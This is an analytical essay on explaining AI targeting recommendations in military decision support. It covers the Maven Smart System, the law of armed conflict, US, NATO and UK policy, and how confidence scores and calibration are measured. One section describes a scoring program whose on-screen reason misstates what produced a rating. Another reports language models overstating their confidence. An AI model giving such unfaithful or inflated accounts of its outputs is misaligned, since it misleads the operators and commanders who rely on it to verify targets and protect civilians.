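# Explaining military AI recommendations, and why confidence scores are not explanations

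## How an AI targeting recommendation reaches a human, and what explaining it means

An AI targeting recommendation is a computer system's output that proposes a person or object as a military target, or ranks it among other targets. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) cites reports of such systems from Gaza and from the war between Russia and Ukraine, and the United States has since used one against Iran. Usually a person decides whether to accept or reject the recommendation, but their review adds something only if they have something to check. Much of the debate about these systems is therefore about what reasons should accompany a recommendation, and whether a number such as a confidence score can replace them.

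The recommendation can take up very little of the screen. The operator might see a marker on an aerial image and a label such as "missile launcher". "Operator" here means any person who must act on the recommendation, whether an analyst, a target developer, a legal adviser or a commander. The screen also has a button to accept the recommendation, and it may show a confidence score, which is a number expressing how likely the output is to be correct.

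*Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, an interactive story from the civilian-harm monitor Airwars, shows a fuller version of that screen. The story is fictional and simplified, but Airwars states that advanced militaries already use the technology in it. An analyst is watching a disused community centre when a phone registered to Christo, aged 30, enters the area. A scoring program rates residents from 1 to 10 on how likely they are to belong to the enemy army, and classes anyone at seven or above as a member. Christo has a seven. The analyst is also shown the evidence: machine-translated social media posts, online contacts who are enemy soldiers, six calls to enemy soldiers in two weeks, and three camera sightings near an enemy base. The analyst has three minutes to confirm or reject the rating, and confirms it after skipping part of the evidence.

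Whether all this information amounts to an explanation depends on what the analyst, and the people later in the process, need to find out.

### From sensor data to approval

Armed forces divide targeting in different ways. Blanchard and Bruun condense US, NATO and Australian doctrine into four phases: setting goals; identifying targets and choosing the means to attack them; carrying out the mission; and assessing the result. The phases overlap and loop back. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) uses narrower stages, including designating, identifying, analysing, tracking, vetting and approving. A simplified composite runs from sensor data through detection, identification, nomination, vetting and legal review to approval. Job titles vary between forces, and in an urgent strike one person may do several of the jobs.

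Satellites, drones, cameras and phone intercepts supply the data. The people who direct those sensors know details that are easily lost later, such as the date of an image or the gaps in coverage. At the detection stage, software looks for changes or patterns and raises an alert. Airwars' algorithms flag twelve sites in a month, including the community centre, where unmarked trucks come and go. To decide whether an alert deserves attention, an analyst needs to know what normally happens at the site and what tends to cause false alarms.

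Identification involves two inferences from separate evidence, first that Christo is carrying the phone and then that he is an enemy fighter. A telecoms register links the SIM card to his name, but that does not prove who is carrying the phone. His link to the enemy army rests on the score. The analyst also has an intercepted text message whose machine translation includes the words "launching soon", but cannot read the dialect, and the duty translator is unavailable. The analyst needs a reliable translation and some idea of what the six calls were about.

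At nomination, a target developer (the specialist who assembles the file on a proposed target) adds the target to a list and states what attacking it would achieve. This requires knowing what the target does for the enemy and how it compares with the alternatives. Ranking software influences this step because, as Blanchard and Bruun observe, it affects which targets its users see, and nobody reviews why a target was not shown.

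During vetting, analysts check the intelligence behind a nomination, preferably analysts who had no part in making it. They need to know the date and origin of each item, and whether two items that seem to agree come from the same source. A legal adviser then considers whether the law permits the attack, which requires facts about how the target is now used and about the civilians nearby (the community centre has dozens of visitors a day). Finally, the commander with authority to approve the strike needs a summary of all this that includes the doubts.

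When people shorten a file, they cut the doubts first. Each stage takes the previous stage's conclusion as its input. Once the analyst clicks, the system treats a person rated seven as a confirmed member of the enemy army and generates an intelligence report for the unit command on that basis. A commander who reads only the report cannot tell that nobody checked the translation. Real briefs can also be short. *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, a BBC article carried by MyJoyOnline, cites a source who had seen a demonstration of the Pentagon's main targeting platform and said officials frequently used the technology to compile one-page briefs for the chain of command.

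### Decision support and autonomous weapons

Christo's analyst is using a decision-support system, which is software that gives people information or recommendations for a decision they formally make themselves. An autonomous weapon system, by contrast, identifies, selects and attacks targets without human intervention once someone has activated it. Neither kind of system has to contain AI. Some definitions of autonomous weapons include landmines, and Nadibaidze and colleagues give the example of a decision-support program that calculates an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed. That program always gives the same output for the same input, and anyone who doubts the answer can redo the calculation. Systems that learn statistical patterns from large amounts of data are hard to explain because it is often difficult to trace how they get from input to output.

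An autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian for a combatant will attack unless something stops it. When a decision-support system makes the same mistake, harm follows only if a person believes the output and acts on it. Blanchard and Bruun conclude that efforts to reduce the risk of decision support must focus on whether users can challenge, correct or disregard a wrong output. Explanation matters in practice because a person who cannot tell a good recommendation from a bad one is a weak safeguard, whatever their formal authority.

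The boundary between decision support and an autonomous weapon depends on how people use the system. The US Patriot air-defence missile has a manual mode, in which the operator engages the target, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system does so independently. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) draws the line at physical control, which leaves missile guidance and the steering of drone swarms outside decision support. That definition is clear enough, but it does not cover the operator who accepts every recommendation. Blanchard and Bruun worry about this user, who becomes a "passive approver". Software used this way works much like an autonomous weapon with a short delay. Nadibaidze and colleagues have a related concern about the word "support", which assumes that the system actually helps.

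### The Maven Smart System

The US military's Maven Smart System covers most of these stages in one product. It grew out of Project Maven, which began in 2017 as a programme for labelling drone imagery. Palantir, an American data-analytics company, developed the present platform. The News International's *Pentagon to adopt Palantir AI as core US military system*, relaying Reuters, reports that Deputy Secretary of Defense Steve Feinberg made Maven a program of record in a letter of 9 March 2026, which brings it stable long-term funding. By September it had replaced "six, eight, ten" other data-analysis systems, according to the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, quoted in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026). In October the Marine Corps opened it to all its commands and organisations (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*).

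Maven combines radar signals, satellite and drone imagery, electronic communications and other sources into a single picture of the battlefield. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, reports that users can generate lists of targets by type (radar stations, missile batteries, communications nodes, senior commanders) and rank them by strategic importance. The software also identifies the friendly unit best placed to strike and generates courses of action that include the direction of attack and the munition. After a strike, it reviews damage reports and produces new lists, all within minutes. Stanley told a Palantir conference in March that commanders could go from identifying a target to acting on it by clicking on a screen, where they had previously consulted eight or nine systems. Palantir maintains that its software makes no lethal decisions and that humans select and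 approve the targets.

Using fewer systems reduces retyping and delays. It may also reduce handovers, which give a second person a chance to ask where a claim came from.

The language models inside Maven are a separate layer, which changed during 2026. Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, says in CBS News' *Transcript* (2026) that the company does not make AI models itself. From late 2024 the platform included Anthropic's model Claude. Military Times reported in March 2026 that Claude ranked targets by strategic importance and drafted legal justifications for the strikes. The BBC's sources described analysts using Maven to organise satellite and drone imagery, which then went into Claude and other language models for tasks such as identifying potential targets.

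By then the Pentagon had already ordered its staff to stop using Claude, after Anthropic refused to lift its restrictions, citing mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. On 27 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth set a six-month deadline for phasing out Anthropic's products, which the department missed. An official told the BBC on 5 October that the Pentagon "has ceased the use of Anthropic products", and the BBC's sources said staff had still been using Claude the week before, including in operations against Iran.

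On 11 October, Sankar said the department had replaced Anthropic's models with models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, along with open-weight models (ones whose trained parameters are available to download) such as Nvidia's Nemotron (Stan, 2026, *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*). He was speaking of the department as a whole, but Belfiore (2026), in *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic*, connects the change to Maven specifically. Sankar's statement is a contractor's claim, and it doesn't specify which model does which job. He also said that users who build AI applications pick their own models. Two officers could therefore receive similar-looking recommendations from different models, and an explanation of how one model produced its output would not apply to the other.

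### Four meanings of "explanation"

An operator who asks "why this target?" may want any of four things. For Christo's rating of seven, they might look like this:

| Term | Definition | An example for Christo |
|---|---|---|
| Model explanation | An account of what in the input and in the model's working produced the output | The six calls raised the rating most; the social media posts hardly moved it |
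| Justification | The evidence and inferences that support the conclusion, whether or not they are what produced it | He calls enemy soldiers and travels near their base; few civilians do both; so he is probably a member |
| Provenance | The record of where each piece of data came from, its date, and any processing since | The calls come from his telecoms provider's log; the posts are in machine translation, with no check by a linguist |
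| General transparency | Information about how the developers built and tested the system as a whole | The data behind the scoring model, and how often it gave civilians a seven or more in tests |

A system can supply any one of these without the others. Suppose the model explanation is correct, and the calls did raise the rating. The analyst then knows what the program did, but not whether calling soldiers is good evidence of being one. Christo may have a brother in the army, or sell bread to the garrison. That is a question about justification, and a person who knows the town could answer it without knowing anything about the model. An engineer looking for a fault in the program needs the model explanation instead.

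The source and age of the data matter to both of them, because a well-built argument can rest on an old photograph. After a US missile hit a school in Minab, Iran, in February 2026, officials said that some military staff had expected Maven to flag dated intelligence, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, which relays a Bloomberg investigation. Palantir, which supplies Maven, said it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding deficiencies in it.

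General transparency concerns the system as a whole rather than a particular recommendation. Probasco and colleagues want commanders to ask how well-defined a system's scope is, whether its training data supports its conclusions, and how often someone updates that data. They give the example of a model trained to find flooded buildings in overhead images of Houston, which may not work well in Germany or Russia, where the landscape looks different. The answers help a commander decide whether to use the system in a given place, but they can't establish whether Christo is a fighter.

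### Faithful and plausible explanations

A model explanation can also be wrong. It is faithful if it correctly reports what produced the output, and merely plausible if it only sounds right to its reader. Imagine that the scoring program displays a reason for Christo's rating, and that an engineer later tests it by changing the inputs:

Suppose the screen shows the reason "Rated seven because of six calls to enemy soldiers." In a test, removing the calls leaves the rating at seven, but changing the person's home district lowers it to four. The displayed reason is therefore wrong, because the rating depended on the home district and would have been the same without the calls.

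The reason on the screen is specific and relevant, and Christo did make the calls. But it gives a false account of how the program rated him, which was largely by where he lives. An analyst with three minutes has no way to notice this and will probably come away more confident.

The calls are evidence regardless of how the program used them, and a commander making a single decision can weigh them on their merits. But the analyst never learns that the score came from the home district, so nobody asks whether half the district also has a seven. The analyst also gets a wrong idea of when to trust the program and applies it to the next resident on the list. The legal justifications that Claude reportedly drafted for Maven's strikes raise the same problem. Such a draft could be legally sound and still have nothing to do with why the target ranked where it did.

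## What law and military policy require to be explained

The law of armed conflict (international humanitarian law) governs attacks and the people who order them, but has no rule about how software produces its output. Military policies on AI address the software, usually with words such as "understandable" or "traceable". For both, it helps to ask what someone must explain, to whom, and whether they must do so during design, before a strike, or after it.

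### The duties in Additional Protocol I

Most of the relevant duties are in Additional Protocol I of 1977, a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States signed the protocol but never ratified it, though the country accepts many of its rules as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined a treaty. In Airwars' fictional story, a scoring program rates a resident named Christo seven out of ten, and his case shows what the duties involve.

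Distinction is the duty to tell civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military ones, and to attack only combatants and military objects. The community centre that Christo enters is a lawful target only if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it would bring a definite advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". The person approving a strike therefore needs to know what is happening in the building now, because what happened there last year isn't enough to establish that it is a lawful target.

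If there is doubt about whether Christo is a civilian, Article 50 requires the attacker to treat him as one. Article 52 contains a similar presumption for places such as schools, houses and churches. The Protocol gives no percentage at which doubt ends. When the UK ratified it, it declared that the presumption about people applies only if "substantial doubt" remains after the commander has assessed the available information. In 2023, the Pentagon revised its Law of War Manual to instruct commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives.

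Whoever set the scoring program's cut-off at seven decided how much doubt the army would accept, and nothing on the analyst's screen explains that choice. If a doubt is lost from the file before the commander reads it, it cannot trigger the presumption of civilian status.

The proportionality rule prohibits an attack if the expected civilian harm would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The commander has to estimate both and compare them, although they have no common unit. A ranked list of targets is little help, because a high rank shows only that one target was placed above another, not what attacking it would achieve or how many civilians are likely to be there at the time.

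Article 57 of the Protocol also requires precautions. Attackers must do "everything feasible to verify" that a target is not civilian, choose means and methods that keep civilian harm low, and cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military one. They must also take "constant care" to spare civilians throughout an operation. States generally understand "feasible" to mean practically possible in the circumstances, including military ones. The duty to verify is the closest the Protocol comes to requiring checkable reasons. Verifying a claim requires information besides the claim itself, so an analyst cannot verify a target by rereading its confidence score.

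These duties apply before and during an attack. At the design stage, Article 36 requires states to determine whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. Reviewers need information about the system as a whole, including test results and known failures. Lawyers disagree about whether decision-support software counts as a means or method of warfare. After a strike, Article 87 requires commanders to report breaches and, where appropriate, to start disciplinary or criminal proceedings, which is difficult if nobody recorded the grounds for the strike.

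None of these articles tells anyone to obtain an explanation from a machine. The dispute is over whether they imply it.

### Sullivan's argument that the duties presuppose reasons

Scott Sullivan, a professor at the US Military Academy at West Point, argues that they do. His article, the Lieber Institute's *Targeting in the Black Box* (2024), goes through distinction, proportionality and precautions in turn. The argument that runs through all three can be set out in four premises:

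1. Whether an attack was lawful often depends on whether the attacker's explanation of it is true.
2. That explanation has to express a person's own judgment about the facts.
3. A person can't make that judgment without knowing what information led to a recommendation and how the system weighed it.
4. Opaque AI systems don't provide this knowledge.

It follows that a commander who relies on an opaque system is in no position to carry out the duties properly.

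The premise about explanations is the least controversial. Sullivan compares the attacker to a police officer who has to justify an arrest or a judge who has to write an opinion. The premise holds best after a strike, when an investigator asks the commander what the target was and why anyone thought so.

Sullivan bases the premise about human judgment on states' own writings. Civilians lose their protection while they take a direct part in hostilities, but the US *Commander's Handbook on the Law of Naval Operations* does not define direct participation. It tells combatants to make an "honest determination" from "all relevant available facts". On military advantage, Canada has written of an "honest and reasonable expectation", and Germany holds that "no abstract calculations" are possible. Sullivan accepts that software may estimate civilian harm very accurately, but doubts that it can do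 the same for military advantage, which changes with the course of the war and the commander's aims.

He attributes opacity to secrecy, users' lack of technical knowledge, and a mismatch between how these systems work and how people think. Security clearances can address the secrecy and training can address the lack of knowledge, but the mismatch is harder to fix. A neural network, the type of model behind most recent AI, may pass its input through millions of calculations, and even a person who followed every one of them would not find a reason in the ordinary sense.

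The weak point is the premise about what a person needs to know, because it combines the information behind a recommendation with how the system weighed it. The analyst needs the information, since nobody can verify that Christo is a fighter without the call records or the camera sightings. But these belong to the justification and its provenance, and an army can put both in the file even if the scoring program is opaque. If six calls and three sightings would convince the analyst without any score, the analyst has made the determination the law requires, and how the program works matters much less.

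Suppose instead that the analyst would have rejected Christo on the same evidence but confirms him because of the seven. Then the program's weighing has decided the case, and nobody has made an honest determination from the facts. Sullivan's argument is strong here, and equally strong against a program that combines expected harm and expected advantage into a single verdict on proportionality, since the commander would be adopting someone else's weighing of the two.

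The argument is weaker against software that marks a tank in a photograph, and Sullivan partly concedes this. He sees the greatest promise for AI in status-based targeting, which means attacking people or equipment for what they are. He is more doubtful about using AI to judge what a civilian has been doing. Even in the easier case, an analyst who judges the displayed evidence independently still depends on the program to select that evidence, and it may leave out details such as Christo's calls to a brother in the army about their mother's health.

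### The reasonable commander

The opposing reading starts from the standard that courts apply to commanders. In the Galić case of 2003, about the siege of Sarajevo, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia asked what a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position could have expected, "making reasonable use of the information available to him or her". This standard concerns what people knew and what they did with it, and doesn't require them to understand every instrument that supplied the information.

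Commanders have long relied on sources they can't explain. Few could describe how a radar set classifies an aircraft, and an intelligence agency may withhold an informant's identity even from the officer who acts on the tip. On this reading, an AI system is one more source. Using it can be reasonable if realistic tests show that it works well for the task, and the duty to take feasible precautions may even favour it if it finds civilians whom a human team would have missed.

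In *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, Lyngaas quotes Gary Corn, a former deputy legal counsel on the staff of the most senior US military officer. Corn expected the investigation into the strike on the school in Minab to examine whether it was "reasonable or unreasonable to rely on the intelligence", and by extension on the output of any AI system involved. Lyngaas also reports that the law places no explicit limits on where armed forces may use AI in the process that leads to a strike, beyond making commanders responsible for the decision and its consequences.

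Corn raises the question but does not answer it. He criticizes the Pentagon's approach to AI, comparing it to sprinting with scissors. His main concerns about autonomous systems are predictability and control, meaning that a commander must be confident that the system will stay within the law. Testing can build that confidence even if nobody can explain a particular output.

A test record describes many cases, but the presumption of civilian status and the duty to cancel an attack apply to the case at hand. A commander can't learn from good average results that the photograph of this building is years out of date. It isn't reasonable to rely on a tool that is nearly always right if the file contains a clear sign that it is wrong this time, and people can act on that sign only if it is still in the file when they receive it. Lyngaas makes the related point that the commander or the commander's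 advisers have to know where the intelligence comes from, whether or not AI has curated it.

The two readings largely agree about provenance, but they disagree about a well-tested system whose sources can be inspected but whose weighing of them cannot. For Sullivan, a commander who acts on its output has lost some control over the legal assessment, while under Corn's question the same commander may have acted reasonably. The second view fits the treaty better, because the articles require people to verify, to weigh harm against advantage and to take care, and a person can do all of this without knowing how a model works internally. That reasoning doesn't extend to a score presented alone, which gives the commander nothing to verify.

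### What the policies of 2020 to 2024 cover

Military policies use the vocabulary of explanation more freely than the treaty does. The table gives the key wording of five of them.

| Policy | What people must be able to understand | Who must understand it | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| US AI ethical principles (2020), "traceable" | "the technology, development processes, and operational methods" | "Relevant personnel" | Development and deployment |
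| NATO principles (2021), "explainability and traceability" | AI applications, which must be "appropriately understandable and transparent" | Not specified | Not specified |
| US Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Enough to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" | Commanders and operators | Design and use of weapons |
| Political Declaration (2023) | Methods, data, design and documentation; the system's capabilities and limitations | Defence personnel; people who use the system or approve its use | Development; training before use |
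| UK principles (2022), applied through JSP 936 (2024) | AI systems "and their outputs" | "Relevant individuals" | Design and use |

"Traceable" is one of five principles that the Pentagon adopted in February 2020. The text describes how engineers build and document a system, and calls for "transparent and auditable methodologies, data sources, and design procedure and documentation". Despite its name, the principle doesn't promise that an officer could trace a recommendation back to its evidence. An army could comply fully by giving its staff faultless documentation of the scoring program, even if the analyst's screen showed only a seven next to Christo's name.

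Directive 3000.09 is the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapon systems, first issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. Its best-known provision concerns human judgment, and Lyngaas observes that the word "appropriate" in it is open to interpretation. *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023), the Pentagon's summary, adds that the people who authorise or operate these weapons must do so with "appropriate care" and in accordance with the law of war. The directive also requires an interface that is "readily understandable to trained operators". Such an interface would help an operator see which target the system has selected and how to stop the attack, but it would not necessarily show why the system selected that target.

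In a letter to the defence secretary, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) writes that the directive's procedures are meant to ensure that weapons function as intended, operate within geographical limits and allow someone to terminate their use. Engineers can test each of these properties without being able to explain any of a system's outputs. The directive is also limited to weapons. Its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes systems that point out potential targets to an operator, but software that compiles target lists far from any weapon, as Maven does, is at best a borderline case.

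NATO's principle has "explainability" in its title but doesn't specify who should understand what. Sullivan notes that the alliance's 2024 revision of its AI strategy reaffirms the principles and acknowledges the arrival of more complex models, yet sets no goals for making them explainable. He sees the same retreat in the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a non-binding text led by the United States, which doesn't mention explainability. In his view, its commitment to transparent methods and data covers what goes into a model but not the model itself.

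He is right about that commitment, but another in the Declaration concerns the operator more directly. States should train the people who use these systems, or approve their use, to understand what the systems can and cannot do. One stated aim is to reduce automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Such training might teach an analyst that the program does badly with dialects, but the analyst would not learn from it that Christo's text message was in a dialect.

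Sullivan suggests that interest in explainable AI faded because the launch of ChatGPT encouraged governments to develop first and explain later, and because many people believe the best-performing models are the hardest to interpret. In 2016, by contrast, the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, described explainable AI as "essential" if soldiers were to "appropriately trust, and effectively manage" their AI partners.

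Of the five policies, only the UK's has wording that plainly covers a single recommendation. The Ministry of Defence published its principles in 2022, and JSP 936, an internal rulebook from November 2024, sets out how defence staff must apply them. The principles require relevant individuals to understand both AI systems and their outputs, with the means of understanding built into the design. Someone therefore has to understand the recommendation itself, and documentation of the program would not be enough. The requirement is still soft, because the ministry decides who the relevant individuals are and how much understanding is appropriate. Its commentary also acknowledges that some machine-learning systems are hard to explain fully. In those cases, the ministry accepts an audit of "either the systems or their outputs" that satisfies the people responsible.

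### US policy in 2026

The Pentagon set out a new AI strategy in January 2026. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department on 9 January to require vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models. This led to the dispute with Anthropic. If a supplier can't impose its own conditions, it can't, for example, forbid the military to use its model to nominate targets without showing the evidence. The only limits on use are then those in the law and the Pentagon's own policies, so the disagreement between Sullivan's reading and Corn's matters more.

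The Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April without announcing it. Bloomberg obtained the unpublished document, and its report appeared in The Straits Times as *Pentagon sees broader role for AI in setting military targets*. The doctrine describes current practice as "human in the loop", with a person initiating each action, and foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". An officer who starts the process has grounds for suspecting a target before any software produces an output and can compare the two, while an officer monitoring a process that the software started may have only the software's grounds.

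The doctrine warns against "over-reliance on AI output without human oversight", says that automation can't replace human thinking, and keeps commanders responsible for compliance with the law of war. It also calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" but, Bloomberg reports, doesn't supply them. None of the passages that Bloomberg quotes requires a recommendation to come with reasons. According to one passage, AI is expected to corroborate information by comparing target data from several platforms. This could help commanders, provided they can see whether the sources are independent.

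Pentagon officials dispute the impression that people are being phased out. In NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a later version of the Bloomberg story, an official says that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions". The statement is about who decides, and leaves open what information that person has to base the decision on.

On 5 June President Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It requires agencies to ensure that the AI they adopt is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and defines all four terms. Controllability, for instance, is the ability to "monitor the operation and outcomes of a system and take corrective action". A program could meet all four definitions without anyone knowing why it produced a given output. The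 memorandum does not use the words "explainable" or "traceable". The closest it comes to requiring explanation is a training curriculum on AI's capabilities and limitations, which, like the definitions, concerns systems in general.

The White House also gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered annual reviews after that. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) still treated the 2023 version as current on 16 September. This suggests that no replacement was public by then, though the Pentagon may have finished one without publishing it, as it did with the targeting doctrine. Gallego had warned in June that a hurried revision might shorten testing or reduce the scope for human judgment.

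It is also unclear whether the revised directive will cover decision support. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes treating the software-driven kill chain as a weapon system in its own right. A draft of the annual defence bill by members of the House of Representatives would extend the directive to AI that is meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about using force. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* lists target development and engagement recommendation among these uses. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute told the magazine that the extension would be a "big change" and that it is almost impossible to understand how such a system reaches a decision.

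The House provision would require auditability and traceability, according to Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026), which reviews the draft as it stood in July alongside the Senate's version and several separate bills. Some of those bills come closer to individual recommendations than anything the Pentagon has adopted:

- Senator Adam Schiff's would have operators assess a system's outputs for compliance with US and international law, which they could hardly do without seeing the grounds.
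- Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's would send uncertain or anomalous outputs to a person for further review.
- Senator Mark Kelly's would preserve records relating to targeting decisions.

Just Security finds that the bills give little guidance on what those records must contain for investigators to reconstruct a decision. It also doubts that people exercise meaningful control if they approve a final output without examining the data and assumptions behind it. The Senate's version of the defence bill would train staff to question and override AI outputs, and require that commanders can "understand the operational context of the weapon system". An officer can understand that context without knowing why the software chose a particular building. As of July, the two chambers had not yet negotiated a joint text, which usually comes to a vote in December or January.

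Reconstruction after the event came up again at a House hearing on 16 September. The official notice, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), gives the subject as the human rights and humanitarian implications of military AI. Oliverio reports that witnesses told the commission that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions, and that they discussed how to audit recommendations and reconstruct them later. Reconstruction is harder than logging who clicked "accept", because an investigator rerunning a recommendation from March 2026 would need the same data and the same model, and the Pentagon has since stopped using Claude.

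### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

States have been discussing autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. Its Seventh Review Conference, which ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026, gave a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding, as News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) regretted that the conference had not agreed on a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules. Around 100 countries wanted such rules fairly soon, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, and decisions under the convention require consensus.

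The ICRC wants the eventual instrument to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons, which its 2021 position describes as weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently "understand, predict and explain". If states adopted that wording, being able to explain an autonomous weapon's effects would become a condition of using it. A military could establish those effects largely through testing and through limits on where and when commanders may use the weapon.

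News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) describes the negotiations as being about autonomous weapons. They don't cover software such as Maven, which proposes a target and waits for a person to click, no matter how little that person knows about the proposal. The general law of armed conflict, including the duty to verify the target, still applies to any resulting strike.

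## What a confidence score measures

A score of 0.90 next to the label "missile launcher" means there is a nine-in-ten chance that the object is a missile launcher only if outputs with that score are correct about nine times in ten. The way software computes scores does not ensure this.

### Where the number comes from

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of categories. Its last step but one is to compute a raw number, z, for each category. A formula called softmax then turns the raw numbers into positive fractions that add up to one:

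pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

If the raw numbers are 3 for missile launcher, 1 for lorry and 0 for tractor, softmax gives about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. The screen shows the highest.

The fractions must add up to one, so they reflect only how the listed categories compare with each other. If the picture shows a crane but the developers provided no category for cranes, the formula still divides the total among launcher, lorry and tractor, and one of them may get a high score.

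Some programs report a score other than the highest probability. In *Improving Model Understanding and Trust with Counterfactual Explanations of Model Confidence*, Le, Miller and colleagues (2022) use the gap between the two highest probabilities, which would give the same picture a score of 0.73. With only two categories, a probability of 0.90 becomes a gap of 0.80. An analyst who switches programs could mistake a change of formula for a change in the evidence. Some ratings aren't probabilities. Airwars' fictional program gives Christo a seven out of ten, which could rank him among the residents without implying that 70% of residents rated seven are fighters.

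A detector has to find objects as well as name them. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes computer-vision models that do both in live satellite and drone video. A typical detector proposes many rectangular boxes and scores each one. In some designs, the score is the probability that the box contains an object, multiplied by the probability that the object, if there is one, belongs to the named category. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8 would give a score of 0.72. The software then drops low-scoring boxes and near-duplicates. An object without a box has no score, and high scores elsewhere in the image don't indicate how many objects the detector missed.

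Language models offer two kinds of confidence score, one of which comes from token probabilities. A model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, computing a probability for every possible next token. If a question has options A to D, a researcher can take the probabilities of those four letters and rescale them to add up to one. But these probabilities depend on what the model has already written. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, found that once a model's written reasoning mentions an answer, the probability of the matching letter is heavily biased. In free text, such as a draft target brief, a model can word the same claim in many ways, so the probability of one wording is not the probability that the claim is true.

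Users can also ask a language model to state its confidence, and the reply is more generated text. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that a model learns how people express certainty, but not how reliable those expressions turn out to be. The numbers do look like imitation. In one test by Michael and colleagues, 91.4% of the confidence figures from ordinary chat models were multiples of 5%, as people's estimates tend to be. For models trained to reason before answering, the share was 61.1%. Yet when the researchers compared stated confidence with token probabilities in three models, the stated figures were often slightly more reliable. How a score is produced doesn't establish its reliability, so someone has to check it against results.

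### Calibration and how to measure it

A score is calibrated if, for every value p,

P(correct | score = p) = p

A model's scores are perfectly calibrated if, among all the outputs with a score of p, a fraction p are correct. To check this, testers need a set of outputs for which they know the right answers. They sort the outputs into bins by score (0.8 to 0.9, for instance) and compare the average score in each bin with the share of correct outputs. A reliability diagram plots the average score on the horizontal axis and the share correct on the vertical axis. Points on the diagonal indicate perfect calibration, and points below it indicate overconfidence.

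Expected calibration error, or ECE, condenses the diagram into one number:

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / N) × |accₘ − confₘ|

Here N is the total number of outputs, nₘ is the number in bin m, accₘ is the share that are correct, and confₘ is their average score. Suppose 600 of 1,000 outputs have an average score of 0.95 and 90% of them are correct, while the other 400 average 0.70 and 60% are correct. The gaps are 0.05 and 0.10, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.07. The ECE doesn't show the direction of each gap, and it can change with the number of bins.

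Calibration differs from accuracy, the share of outputs that are correct, and from discrimination, the ability to separate good cases from bad ones. Suppose 30% of the sites an alert program flags are military, and a forecaster who knows only this gives every site a score of 0.30. The forecaster is perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of zero, and treating every score below 0.50 as "civilian" would be right 70% of the time. But the scores can't help anyone choose between two sites, because they are all the same.

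A common measure of discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen military site has a higher score than a randomly chosen civilian one, with ties counting as half. A forecaster who gives every site the same score gets 0.5, the same as guessing. A program that gave 0.60 to every military site and 0.50 to every civilian one would get a perfect 1.0 despite being badly calibrated.

The Brier score reflects both properties. It is the average of (p − y)², where y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. The forecaster's score is 0.21. A calibrated program that gave 0.90 to a quarter of the sites and 0.10 to the rest would score 0.09 and be much more useful.

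### Results for language models

Michael and colleagues tested 11 language models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions, including science trivia, logic problems and reading passages. On average, the models' stated confidence in their preferred answers was 88%, and 79% of those answers were right.

The average combines overconfidence on hard questions with underconfidence on easy ones, a tendency psychologists also find in people. To vary the difficulty without changing the type of question, the researchers asked the models to guess the age at which a person of a given sex and minimum age would die, and to state how likely the guess was to fall within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. They calculated the true probabilities from US life tables. The models' confidence averaged 34.2% for the one-year range, where the true probability was 9.6%, and 80.5% for the 20-year range, where it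 was 92.0%.

For an operator, this is an awkward kind of error, because the scores are most inflated on the cases that most need checking.

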